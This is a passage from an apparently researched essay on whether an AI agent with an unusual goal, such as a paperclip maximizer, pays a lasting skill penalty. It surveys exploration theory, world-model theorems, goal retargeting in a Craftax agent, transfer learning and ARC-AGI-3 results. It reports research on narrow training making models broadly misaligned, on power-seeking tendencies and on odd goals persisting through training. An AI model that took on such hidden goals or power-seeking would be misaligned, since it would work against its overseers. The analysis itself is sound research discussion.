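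This suggests an agent that wants paperclips before it learns other things would keep some of that goal through later training on profit, but would also learn to value profit. An agent that learned its skills from ordinary tasks and got its unusual goal last would also have both goals. It would still value profit, and if the two goals had something in common, such as full order books, much of the training meant for paperclips might strengthen that shared aim instead.

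The study also leaves out the pressure that Ruthenis considers decisive. In the mazes Brown and Young used to draw conclusions about lasting values, the second stage contained only the new object, so an agent that still liked red crosses lost nothing by it. Ruthenis's argument concerns agents whose old goals keep distracting them and lowering their scores. Training that punished an agent for visiting red crosses could well have a stronger effect. Brown and Young acknowledge that they used one kind of network in one kind of environment, with at most two stages and a single run for each training sequence. Heading for a cross is also very different from wanting something as a person or a planner does.

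Research on language models gives a further reason to doubt that training on one task leaves other behavior unchanged. Brown and Young cite a January 2026 *Nature* paper by Jan Betley and colleagues on how further training on a narrow task can leave a language model broadly misaligned, behaving badly well outside that task. This is a problem for the second step of the proposal as well as the first. The paperclip agent learns its own heuristics by training on narrow jobs such as running a wire mill, and that training might also change how it behaves in a bank or a laboratory. If it did, the agent would have to check its goal after every new trade it learned.

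## How much skill is shared between goals

If the paperclip agent does keep its goal while it learns, the penalty for having that goal depends on how much of its learning helps it make paperclips. In the cost model, the penalty in a single domain more than tripled when a tenth of the general skills suited only usual goals. Nobody seems to have measured this share for anything as complicated as running a business. But in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards, theorists have worked out how much experience an agent needs to prepare for a goal it hasn't been given yet. Others have proved what an agent must know if it is good at many goals, and one researcher gave a trained game-playing program new rewards to see how much of it had to change.

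### States, actions and episodes

These theorists usually model the world as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in one of *S* *states* and the agent chooses one of *A* *actions*. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. An *episode* is a run of *H* steps, after which the agent starts again. The reward function gives the agent between 0 and 1 at each step, and a policy is good enough if its expected total reward is within a small amount ε of the best possible.

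In a small wire mill, for example, a state might be "plenty of wire, machine working, no orders", the actions might be buying, bending, selling and repairing, and an episode might be a month of 20 working days. The machine jams equally often at full speed whether the owner wants profit or paperclips, and only the reward function differs. In this model, an agent's competence consists of knowledge of how the world responds to actions, which every goal shares, and a policy, which is specific to one goal.

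### Preparing for a goal nobody has named

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, divided learning into two phases. In the first, the agent acts in the world with no reward and records what happens. In the second, it receives a reward function and has to find a good policy from its records, without further experience. The reward function can be anything, even one chosen by an opponent who has studied the records.

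In their method, the agent learns a policy for each state and each step of the episode that reaches that state at that step as often as possible. It does this by pretending that the reward is 1 for being there at that step and 0 otherwise. It then follows a random mixture of these policies and counts which states followed each action in each state. These counts give it a model of the world, and once it has a reward function, it can use any standard planning method on the model. The agent can ignore states that no policy would reach with more than a tiny probability, because the reward at each step is at most 1 and those states could add almost nothing to its total.

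Jin and colleagues proved that an agent can prepare for every possible reward in at most about *H*⁵*S*²*A*/ε² episodes, leaving out logarithms and smaller terms, and that no method can do it in fewer than about *H*²*S*²*A*/ε². An agent that knows its reward from the beginning needs about *H*²*SA*/ε² if the world's probabilities are the same at every step, and the lower limit for preparing for every reward also holds in such a world. Preparing for every possible reward therefore takes at least *S* times as much experience as preparing for one, or a thousand times as much if the mill has 1000 states.

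The number of states matters so much because the goal may be chosen after the data is collected. Imagine a lever that sends a lorry to one of 1000 towns, each equally likely. An agent wants the lorry to reach certain towns and needs to know how often the lever achieves that. If those towns are fixed in advance and the agent watches 400 trips, the share that ended in the right towns will usually be within five percentage points of the true figure, even with a million towns. But suppose someone reads the record of the 400 trips and only then decides that the right towns are exactly the ones the lorry visited, of which there will be about 330. Judging by the record, the lever always works, when in fact it works about a third of the time. To avoid this error for every possible choice of towns, the agent has to learn how often the lorry goes to each one, which takes on the order of 1000 times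 as many trips. Jin and colleagues prove their lower limit with a similar setup, which has one starting state and many end states that are almost equally likely.

The paperclip agent's goal, however strange, was fixed before the agent learned anything, or at least independently of what it saw, so the goal was not chosen to exploit gaps in the agent's records. Jin and colleagues left open whether preparing for such a goal would take less data.

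### A fixed list of goals

*Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) showed that an agent can explore before it knows its goals. The agent has to prepare for *N* tasks, which are fixed in advance but hidden while it explores. It gives each action in each state a bonus that shrinks every time it tries that action there. It always heads for the places where the bonuses still to come look largest, so it keeps visiting every state it can reach. The bonus depends only on the number of attempts, so the agent can explore without any reward.

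The number of episodes it needs is at most a constant times

(log *N* + ι) *H*⁵*SA*/ε²,

where ι is another logarithm, log(*SAHK*/*p*), with *K* the number of episodes and *p* the allowed chance of failure. For a single hidden task, log *N* is zero. The limit is then the same as the one for a closely related method that sees its reward from the start. Zhang and colleagues conclude, with some surprise, that going after reward while learning doesn't necessarily make the learning faster.

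Preparing for more tasks adds little to the experience the agent needs. Suppose the mill has 1000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the agent accepts a 1% chance of failure, and *K* is a trillion. Then ι is about 44. For a million tasks, log *N* is about 14, so the limit rises from 44 to 58 times *H*⁵*SA*/ε², or by about a third. Learning the million tasks separately would take a million times as much experience as learning one.

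This agrees with the thousandfold increase that Jin and colleagues found, because log *N* is close to *S* when the list includes every possible reward. Even if each of the 1000 states could only be good or worthless, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different goals, and the natural logarithm of that number is 693.

*Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) later improved these results with a method that needs essentially as little experience for a fixed list of goals as any method could need for one reward known in advance. The list can be as long as any fixed power of *S*, *A* and *H*, so with 1000 states it could contain a billion goals. The paper's formulas allow the world's probabilities to change from one step to the next. This makes the world harder to learn, so a single known reward requires *H*³*SA*/ε² instead of the earlier *H*²*SA*/ε².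 The table applies these formulas to the mill as if its machine could behave differently from day to day, with a permitted shortfall of 1 out of a possible 20. The figures leave out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, and the formulas strictly hold only when ε is small enough, so the ratios are much more meaningful than the totals.

| What the agent has to be ready for | Episodes | In the example |
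|---|---|---|
| One reward, known from the start | *H*³*SA*/ε² | 80 million |
| A fixed list of rewards, revealed later | *H*³*SA*/ε² | 80 million |
| Every possible reward | *H*³*S*²*A*/ε² | 80 billion |

The paperclip agent belongs in the second row because its one unusual goal counts as a list with a single entry. It needs about as much experience as a rival that knew from the start that its goal was profit. It then has to turn its model into a policy, which takes roughly 200 million multiplications (one for each combination of step, state, action and next state), or about a second on an ordinary computer. The rival does a similar calculation for profit. In a world this small, nearly everything an agent learns is useful for every goal, so an unusual goal takes almost no extra experience or computation.

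### Where the small mill is misleading

The agent in these theorems explores for its own sake, while the paperclip agent in the proposal learns its general skills from tasks that other people set. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent guided by one task may neglect parts of the world that don't matter to that task but matter a great deal to another. For example, a mill run for profit stops making paperclips when its warehouse is full of unsold ones, so its records don't show whether the warehouse floor would hold ten million more.

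The method of Jin and colleagues guarantees against such gaps. For any state that is reasonably easy to reach, its records include each action there at least 1/(2*SAH*) times as often as the best policy for getting there would take it. In the mill that is only one part in 400,000, but a profit-seeker's records might leave out some states and actions entirely. The paperclip agent would then have to fill the gaps itself. How much extra learning this takes depends on how much of its goal involves states its teachers never visited.

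The theorems also cover experience but not memory, which was part of Millidge's concern. A complete model of the mill has 10 million probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state, while a finished policy has only 20,000 entries, one for each state at each step. Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't build a model, but it needs its exploration records to learn each new task. So in this theory, an agent can learn further goals with little extra experience only if it stores much more than a single goal would require.

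A real mill has far more than 1000 states, since every bolt can be tight or loose. No agent could visit them all even once, so it has to assume that states it hasn't seen resemble those it has. Jin and colleagues left this kind of learning for future work. Each new field also has its own states, so the agent has to explore from scratch unless experience of earlier fields shortens the exploration. A separate body of theory deals with how much earlier tasks help with new ones.

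### Competence at many goals implies a model

If the paperclip agent learns from teachers with other goals, it would help to know that skill at those goals brings knowledge useful for its own. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a result of this kind in *General agents contain world models* (2025). People often cite an earlier result, Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970), as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues think the theorem shows much less, because it would count a rule that always takes the same action as a model of the world.

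Their own theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal and then acts. The simplest goal is to reach any of a set of states, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of such subgoals, or a choice between sequences. Their example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, which takes many steps in the right order, or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The theorem allows the agent a failure rate δ, which means that its chance of achieving any goal up to a given depth is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

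The theorem rests on several assumptions about the world. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities don't change over time, the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and it can see which state it is in. The agent's choices also contain no randomness. Under these conditions, someone who can only watch how the agent responds to different goals can work out the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

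√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where *n* is the greatest depth the agent can handle.

The proof works by giving the agent choices between two goals. Suppose a bending machine jams on 30% of its runs. We ask the agent either to pull the left-hand lever first and then have at most 20 jams in the next hundred runs, or to pull the right-hand lever first and then have more than 20. A competent agent pulls the right-hand lever, because about 30 jams are likely. If the threshold is 40 instead, it pulls the left. As the threshold rises, the agent's choice switches near 30, so an observer can estimate the jam rate from its choices, even if nothing inside the agent looks like a table of probabilities.

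With *P* at 0.3, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about seven percentage points. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error can be up to 20 points at that depth, but only two points at a depth of 10,001. So an agent that can complete very long sequences, even if it often fails, must have an accurate model of its world.

This supports the proposal's first step. Richens and colleagues observe that the proof uses only about *n* goals, so skill at a fairly small set of simple tasks can, in principle, imply enough knowledge to plan for any goal in the same world. An agent that had learned to serve many customers with different requests would have learned most of what it needed to make paperclips there. The paper's experiment suggests that agents can fall short of the theorem's condition and still have much of this knowledge.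 The researchers generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, trained agents on random wandering in it, and tried to recover its probabilities from the agents' choices. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the condition, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random, provided its failure rate is below a half, and it need not see the whole state of the world. Randomness makes the recovered model a little worse, raising the largest possible error from about five points to about seven in the jamming example with a 10% failure rate and a depth of 201. Cifuentes also proved a version in which the agent only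 has to choose between two particular sequences of events at a time, whereas the older proof combined huge numbers of sequences into one question.

### What the model leaves out

An agent that cares only about the next step is an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect such agent may reveal nothing about its world's probabilities. It could know that running the machine slowly is the best way to avoid a jam today without knowing how often the machine jams at either speed. So learning from many very short tasks doesn't guarantee the knowledge that a long project needs.

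Rare events are another gap, and probably a more important one for unusual goals. If a jam has a probability of one in a thousand, the formula at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10% allows an error of about five in a thousand. The agent might behave as if jams were several times more common than they are, or as if they never happened. Either error would have had little effect on its performance on its teachers' goals, but would do much more harm on a goal that depends on exactly that event, such as collecting wire that has snapped in one peculiar way.

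The theorem also applies only to agents that are good at many goals they receive as instructions. A profit-seeker that has only ever pursued profit doesn't meet that condition, and it might need little more than a stored policy. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that in earlier theorems of this type, the agent gets its task, or the kind of world it is in, as an explicit input. In that paper, the agent sees only its own experience, so anything it knows about the world must be in its memory. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the knowledge exists somewhere in the agent's policy, and the agent might not use it to plan. The paperclip agent could therefore have the facts about jamming without being able to work out from them a good way to run the mill for paperclips.

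The theorem also helps explain why new fields take so much learning. Richens had proved earlier, with Everitt, that an agent able to adapt to many changes in its surroundings must have learned what causes what. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with a new goal in the same world requires strictly less knowledge. Suppose a machine in a mill tends to be hot whenever it is loud. An agent can pursue any goal in the mill if it knows how likely each combination of heat and noise is after each action. If the owner then installs a cooling system, the agent has to know whether the heat or something else was causing the noise. This is encouraging for an agent with an odd goal, because it needs the extra knowledge to handle the change in surroundings, which its rivals face too.

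### Why different goals favour the same first moves

Different goals can share actions as well as knowledge. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explain why with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. Going left means dying to a ghost at once, and going right means surviving to eat either a cherry or an apple. An agent gives the three outcomes values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest value in two of the six possible orders, and in the other four the agent should go right. Agents that most want the cherry and agents that most want the apple make the same first move because going right keeps more outcomes available.

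The theorem is more general and doesn't require the agent to choose the best outcome. It requires the decision procedure to be *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another, for example from those that don't need steel to those that do. This means that for every setting of the procedure that leads it to choose an outcome without steel, there must be *n* rearrangements of that setting that lead it to choose one with steel. These must be settings the procedure could really have, and no rearranged setting may count twice. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, under these conditions, in any family of settings that are rearrangements of one another, at least *n* times as many lead the procedure to choose an outcome with steel as lead it to choose one without.

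If a mill could make 99 products with steel and one without, an agent that picks the product it values most would want steel under at least 99 times as many arrangements of its values as it would not. A paperclip agent and its rivals therefore have a strong reason to begin by learning how to buy steel. After the first purchase they need different machines, and the theorem gives no reason to expect their later choices to match. It also doesn't predict a preference between two options that each lead to 50 products.

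"Most goals" means most rearrangements of values over a list of outcomes. A rearrangement need not be a likely goal or one that training tends to produce, and an agent with an unusual goal might well be in the minority. For example, an agent that wanted to own as little as possible would be one of the few with no use for steel. The result also depends on what the agent has values about. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player begins on a platform and has five possible first actions. If an agent values the actions themselves, four of the five rule out climbing down the ladder. But in a version where the player dies unless it climbs down, most goals about what happens later make climbing down the best first move.

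They then ask what learning programs would do in that game. A program called DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing its reward can't make it seek anything outside. A better explorer, such as Go-Explore, can discover what the other rooms contain, and changing its reward can send it to any of them. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that impressive learning methods are often impressive because people can train them to produce many different results. If they are right, more general capability will often make unusual goals easier to train for.

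The training process, not the agent it produces, can be directed at different results. One process could produce an agent that wants paperclips or an agent that wants profit, and both would buy steel first. This doesn't imply that anyone could easily turn the profit-seeking agent into the paperclip-seeking one, which is closer to what the proposal needs.

### New rewards for an old agent

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a write-up by a researcher in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, describes an attempt to redirect a trained agent. The researcher took up Wentworth's idea of retargeting a general planner and looked for one inside a small neural network with about five million parameters. The researcher trained the network for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which the player survives, fights monsters, gathers materials and makes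 tools. The game rewards a long series of achievements, many of which depend on others. For example, a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. An agent might therefore learn to plan for subgoals.

The researcher first looked for a goal in the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes at each moment as it plays. If the network kept a record of what it was trying to do, a simple statistical tool called a linear probe might detect it, and changing the record might change what the agent did. The probes tried to predict which achievement the agent would complete next, what it would gather or craft next, and which square it would interact with. They did well, but probes given only the game's current state did about as well, because a player's surroundings and inventory often make it clear what to do next. Adjusting the activations along the directions the probes had found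 didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

The other attempt was more successful. The researcher made copies of the agent and trained each for another 50 million steps with a single new reward, while penalising large changes to the weights. There were twelve rewards:

- killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons;
- making torches or arrows;
- gathering coal, iron, stone or wood;
- placing stone on water or on lava.

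The researcher then took the weights that had changed most in each copy and put them into the original agent. Changing between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough to make the original agent do as well at the new task as the retrained copy.

The weight changes also seem to depend on the task. When the researcher retrained on the same reward with five different sets of randomly generated game worlds, many of the same weights changed most each time, whereas randomly chosen sets of weights would have had almost no overlap. Killing zombies and killing skeletons changed many of the same weights, which makes sense because both require finding monsters and surviving a fight. In most cases, combining the weights for two tasks produced an agent that pursued both, a little like Brown and Young's maze agents that kept valuing their first object after learning to pursue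 a second.

Fifty million steps is 5% of a billion, which happens to be the same proportion as the cost model's 50 units beside 1000 for an unusual goal in its first domain. If these twelve rewards were unusual goals, the experiment would be good evidence that nearly all of an agent's skill is shared and that a new goal needs only a small, fairly separate addition.

The twelve goals weren't unusual, though. The original game already rewarded ten of them the first time the agent did them, and placing stone on water or lava helps the agent get around. The researcher chose them partly because the agent might already have had them as goals. A better comparison would have included something that the first billion steps had taught the agent to avoid, such as standing next to lava for as long as possible. The small number of changed weights is also partly a result of the penalty on large changes.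 The researcher set the budget of 50 million steps, so it doesn't show how little training would have been enough, or how much a new network would have needed to learn the same task from scratch.

The researcher cautions that the new weights may only have strengthened the agent's existing habits, so that it went for coal more readily whenever it saw some. The agent seemed to have separate sets of weights for particular goals and no shared set that someone could direct at an arbitrary goal, and the researcher found no sign of long-range planning that could be redirected. Adjusting an existing habit takes little training, but it doesn't resemble the second step of the proposal, in which the agent works out new rules of thumb for a goal that none of its habits serve.

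The theorem about world models doesn't contradict this. The Craftax agent had one fixed reward scheme and never received a goal as an instruction, so the theorem doesn't require it to contain a model that would serve other goals. Networks of this sort can plan, though. The write-up mentions research on another agent, trained in a similar way, that searched both forwards and backwards when it planned far ahead. But that agent's environment gave the researchers no practical way to redirect the search to a different goal.

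The researcher suggests that agents built on large language models may be easier to redirect, because their training text may have taught them goals of almost every kind. One of Millidge's commenters made a similar point about foundation models. Predicting text is the closest practical counterpart to exploring without a reward, but the text comes from people with ordinary interests, and its coverage is very uneven. A paperclip agent might benefit, because people have written a good deal about what a paperclip maximizer would do. An agent that wanted river pebbles weighing a prime number of grams would have much less relevant text to learn from.

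## How cheaply a capable learner masters an unfamiliar goal

The Craftax agent needed only a little more training to pursue new rewards, but those rewards resembled what it already did, so the experiment doesn't show how much effort an unfamiliar goal would take. In the cost model, an agent with an unusual goal puts 50 units into heuristics in each domain, while its rival puts in 10. How much a capable learner could narrow that gap depends mostly on how well its earlier tasks covered what the new goal requires and how soon it can tell whether it is succeeding.

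### What a hundred buyers have in common

Suppose an agent learns to predict, from a photograph of a piece of scrap metal, what each of a hundred buyers would pay for it. It does better to train one neural network that turns the photograph into ten numbers, such as the metal's weight, thickness and purity, and then learn a simple rule for each buyer that turns those numbers into a price. If it trained a separate network for each buyer, every network would have to learn to recognise steel. Researchers call the ten numbers a *representation*. For a new buyer, the agent can reuse the representation and needs to learn only one more simple rule.

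Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, worked out how many examples this takes. In their model, the answer to task *j* for an input *x* is *f*ⱼ(*h*(*x*)) plus some noise, where *h* is the representation that all the tasks share and *f*ⱼ is the task's own rule. The learner first gets *n* examples from each of *t* tasks and finds the *h* and the rules that together fit them best. It sees only the prices, never the true ten numbers. It then keeps *h* fixed and uses *m* examples from a new task to find that task's rule. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its error on the new task exceeds the best possible error by at most

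(1/ν) × √( (C(H) + *t*·C(F)) / (*nt*) ) + √( C(F) / *m* ).

C(H) measures how complicated the shared representation can be, and C(F) measures how complicated one task's rule can be. In many models, each is roughly the number of values the learner has to set. The symbol ν stands for how well the old tasks cover what the new task might need. For now, we assume that ν equals 1.

The part before the plus sign is the error from a faulty representation. All *nt* examples help the agent learn *h*, so the complexity of *h* is spread over every buyer the agent has dealt with. The term *t*·C(F) appears because the agent also has to learn each old buyer's rule, and one buyer's examples don't help with another's. The part after the plus sign is the error from learning the new task. It contains C(F) and *m* but not C(H), because the agent doesn't have to learn about scrap metal again.

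Suppose, with invented numbers, that C(H) is 10,000, C(F) is 10, and each of the hundred old buyers supplies 100,000 examples. The representation then adds about 0.03 to the limit on the error, and 1000 examples from the new buyer add 0.1. An agent that learned only from the new buyer would need about 560,000 examples to get the same guarantee. Because these are guarantees, real learners may need fewer examples than either figure, but the proposal depends on the difference between them.

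An earlier theory gave a weaker guarantee, which improved with the number of old tasks but not with the number of examples from each. Tripuraneni and colleagues added a condition on how varied the old tasks are and got an error bound that falls with every example. A paperclip agent could therefore acquire its representation from a few jobs it studied thoroughly, as long as those jobs met the condition. It would then need no more examples to learn the rule for paperclips than its rival needs to learn the rule for profit.

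### What the old tasks never needed

The condition on variety causes difficulty for an unusual goal. Suppose that one of the ten numbers should be springiness, meaning how far the metal bends and still returns to its shape, but none of the hundred buyers pays more for it. A representation that gets springiness completely wrong then fits the agent's examples as well as the correct one, so the agent is in the same position as the scrap dealer that never learned which pieces bend. Once its representation is fixed, no number of examples from a paperclip factory will let it predict which wire the factory needs.

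Tripuraneni and colleagues define ν by comparing the average error that a faulty representation causes on the old tasks with the worst error it could cause on a new task. If a fault that causes little error on the old tasks can cause a large one on a new task, ν is close to zero and 1/ν is very large.

When each rule is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, ν depends on how the old tasks' coefficients are spread out. Suppose the representation has just two numbers, weight and springiness. If half the buyers care only about weight and half only about springiness, ν is about 0.5, so the error from the representation doubles. If 99 buyers care only about weight and one cares only about springiness, ν is about 0.01, so the error from the representation is multiplied by 100. The agent would need about 2500 times as many examples from the *old* buyers to bring this error down to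 its level in the even split, because the error falls only with the square root of the number of those examples. More examples from the paperclip factory would reduce only the error in the factory's own rule.

That is a worst case over every new task the agent might meet. A new buyer who cared only about weight would be easy to serve, even if few earlier buyers had cared about springiness. An agent's unusual goal requires little new learning if it combines familiar features in an odd proportion, but much more if it depends on features that nobody else's goal ever made worth learning. Wanting a huge number of paperclips seems mostly to be the first kind of goal, since steel prices, machine speeds and delivery times matter to many people. Wanting wire that had snapped in one peculiar way would be the second kind.

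The theory also doesn't cover the goal of finding pebbles that weigh a prime number of grams. Every trader understands weight, but no simple combination of familiar features will pick out 7 and 11 while rejecting 9. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the new task's rule belongs to the same simple family as the old ones. One of their examples allows a new rule that differs slightly from a blend of the old rules, but the limit on the error then includes the size of that difference, which no amount of data removes. The engineer could sort the pebbles because she had learned arithmetic at school as well as weighing.

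They also assume that the agent meets the same kinds of input in every task. A paperclip agent wouldn't, because its goal leads to situations few profit-seekers have met, like the warehouse with ten million unsold paperclips. Their learner also keeps its representation fixed when it moves to the new task. Engineers usually adjust the representation, which is called fine-tuning, and the Craftax researcher did much the same by retraining the whole network. An agent that fine-tunes could learn about springiness from the factory's own examples. If most of its representation was still right, it would need more than the 1000 examples that a new rule takes, but fewer than the 560,000 needed to start from nothing. Tripuraneni and colleagues leave the theory of fine-tuning for later work.

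### Searching through every program

Some methods solve unfamiliar problems without drawing on any earlier task. They show how much effort an agent with plenty of time but no relevant heuristics would need to master a new goal.

Leonid Levin's *universal search* works on problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as finding two whole numbers that multiply to a given large number. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes the method as running every possible computer program at once and checking whatever each one produces. A program of *l* bits gets 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, so shorter programs get more. If a program of that length solves the problem, the search finds an answer in at most 2ˡ times as long as that program takes to run and have its answer checked.

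Nobody has to know the right program, or even that it exists, and the strangeness of the problem makes no difference. But the factor 2ˡ is about a million for a 20-bit program and about 10¹⁵ for a 50-bit one, and useful programs are usually far longer. An agent with a stock of good subroutines could write the right program in fewer bits, and each bit removed would halve the search time. If what it had learned elsewhere made the program for running a wire mill 20 bits shorter, it would find that program about a million times faster. This illustrates simply why convergent skills would help with a goal that nobody had pursued before.

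Hutter designed an algorithm that avoids the multiplying factor. It applies to any problem with an exact formal statement, and it solves the problem in at most

5 × *t*(*x*) + *d* × (the time needed to calculate *t*(*x*)) + *c*

steps. Here *t*(*x*) is a time limit for any program that provably solves the problem within that limit, and *d* and *c* depend on the program but not on the particular case *x*. The algorithm does three jobs at once. With a tenth of its time it goes through all possible mathematical proofs, in order, and picks out those that show that some program solves the problem within some time limit. With another tenth it calculates what those limits come to for the case in hand. It spends the remaining 80% running whichever program currently has the lowest limit, for one step, then two, then four, doubling each time until a program finishes.

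Hutter's example is multiplying two square tables of numbers with *n* rows each. The ordinary method takes about 2*n*³ steps, and a known faster method takes a constant multiple of *n*²·⁸¹. Nobody knows whether any method takes only a constant multiple of *n*² log *n*. If one does, and can be proved to work, then his algorithm already takes at most about five times as many steps on large enough tables, even though nobody has found that method.

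For a defender of the one-time cost, this is close to an ideal result. The constant *c* is a fixed number of steps for a new problem, and it becomes a negligible share of the total as the cases get larger. But Hutter calls the constants "tremendous", and gives *c* as roughly 40 × 2^(*L*+1) × *L*², where *L* is the length in bits of the proof that the program works. Even for a proof of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen letters of text, *c* is about 10³⁶ steps, which would take a computer running a billion billion steps a second some 30 billion years. Hutter warns that the usual notation of computer science can seriously mislead for this reason, because it leaves out constants.

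The agent would also have to repeat the search in every new field, because a different problem needs a different program and a different proof. A rival that already had a good program for its own goal could skip the search. Universal methods therefore show that the penalty for an unusual goal is bounded on well-defined problems, which is much weaker than showing that it is small.

Running a business isn't a well-defined problem either. The algorithm needs a formal statement of what counts as a solution, and Hutter says that his theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems. AIXI-tl, his related design for an agent in an unknown environment and Yudkowsky's example, does at least as well as any agent that stays within a given limit on time and program length l. But its own computing time also grows as 2ˡ.

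### Learning within minutes

Practical systems do better than universal search by practising on many tasks that resemble the ones they will meet. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a good example, an agent called AdA. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team argued that an agent with limited powers will always meet some tasks that it can't do at the first attempt but could learn by trial and error if it learned quickly enough. They trained AdA to learn in that way.

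AdA lives in a simulated three-dimensional world of coloured shapes. Each task has a goal, which AdA receives in code, and a set of rules, which may be hidden from it. For instance, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come near each other. If the goal requires a purple cube, AdA has to experiment to find out which objects to combine. It gets a reward only while the goal is satisfied. A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets but AdA's memory doesn't, so in the next trial it can use what it learned.

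The team trained AdA for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks, using an automatic method to pick tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it at the time. Training adjusted the network's weights so that it got better at using its memory to learn. After training, the weights stayed fixed, and AdA stored anything it learned about a new task only in its memory. Even if each training step was a single frame of the simulation, the steps add up to more than a century of play, while eight trials at a new task take at most five minutes and twenty seconds.

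AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of 1000 new tasks of the kind it had trained on. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, though the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. In one of these tasks, AdA tried different pairs of objects until it found the right one, and later collected the right objects by a shorter route. After eight trials, it did nearly as well on the hand-written tasks as a version that had trained on them.

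This is a toy-scale version of the proposal's second step, in which learning how to learn takes an enormous amount of training and each new task then takes very little. But AdA failed a task that people could solve, in which it had to use one object as a tool to move another, a situation that was extremely rare in its training. We would expect this gap from the theory of shared representations, and an unusual goal probably carries the same risk. AdA's training goals were also far more varied than those of real teachers are likely to be.

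Networks of the same size scored higher on new tasks after training on AdA's pool of 25 billion tasks than after training on a pool of 200 million. The improvement was especially clear on the tasks they did worst, and it was larger for the bigger of the two networks tested. If unusual goals tend to be among an agent's worst tasks, training on a wider variety of tasks would improve its performance on them more than on most others.

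An agent can also learn a *learning rule*, the procedure by which experience changes its behaviour. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used a computer search to find such a rule instead of designing it by hand. According to a reader's summary, *Paper Notes* (2026), the rule beat earlier hand-designed rules on Atari games, with an average score of 13.86 on the field's standard scale after leaving out the best and worst quarters of the results. The rule also worked on sets of games not used in the search, including NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game. When the researchers ran the search on a more varied collection of environments, they found a better rule.

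A learning rule is about as independent of any particular goal as a skill can be, since it contains no facts about wire or markets. But an agent that uses it still has to train at length on each new game, so the rule reduces the training needed per domain without eliminating it. A better rule also speeds up the paperclip agent's rival, but the relative penalty still shrinks. In the cost model with a hundred domains, a rule that let both agents learn heuristics five times as fast would lower the paperclip agent's total from 6000 to 2000 and its rival's from 2000 to 1200, cutting the penalty from 200% to about 67%.

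The rule may not suit every kind of reward. Oh and colleagues found that it had come to predict important future events, such as large rewards and how undecided the agent would be. These predictions are useful in games that give rewards fairly often, but they might be less useful to an agent that succeeds once in ten years.

### Games that don't state their goals

AdA received its goal, but players of ARC-AGI-3 have to work out the goal themselves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, published this collection of small video games in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, describes a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a handful of actions, such as pressing one of five keys or selecting a cell. The game changes only when the player acts, and nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning.

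The designers tried hard to make old heuristics useless. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and require only ideas that people have very early in life, such as that objects persist and can block one another. The designers treated two games as too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They used this test, in effect a measure of shared skill, to keep small the advantage that learning one game gave in another.

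Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. At the March release, the best AI system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. For each level a system finishes, its score is the human baseline number of actions divided by the number the system took, squared. The foundation stops a system after about five times the human number of actions, so any level it finishes earns at least about 4%. A total of 0.50% therefore means that the system finished hardly any levels.

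By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the same private games with the standard *harness*, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, and the standard one lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. With a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, Astra scored 99.9%. At its highest reasoning setting on that harness, it took fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

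Earlier systems may have lacked memory more than ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also did far better when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. With both settings on, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official conditions. An agent that forgets its reasoning after every move has to work out its heuristics again at each decision, instead of learning them once.

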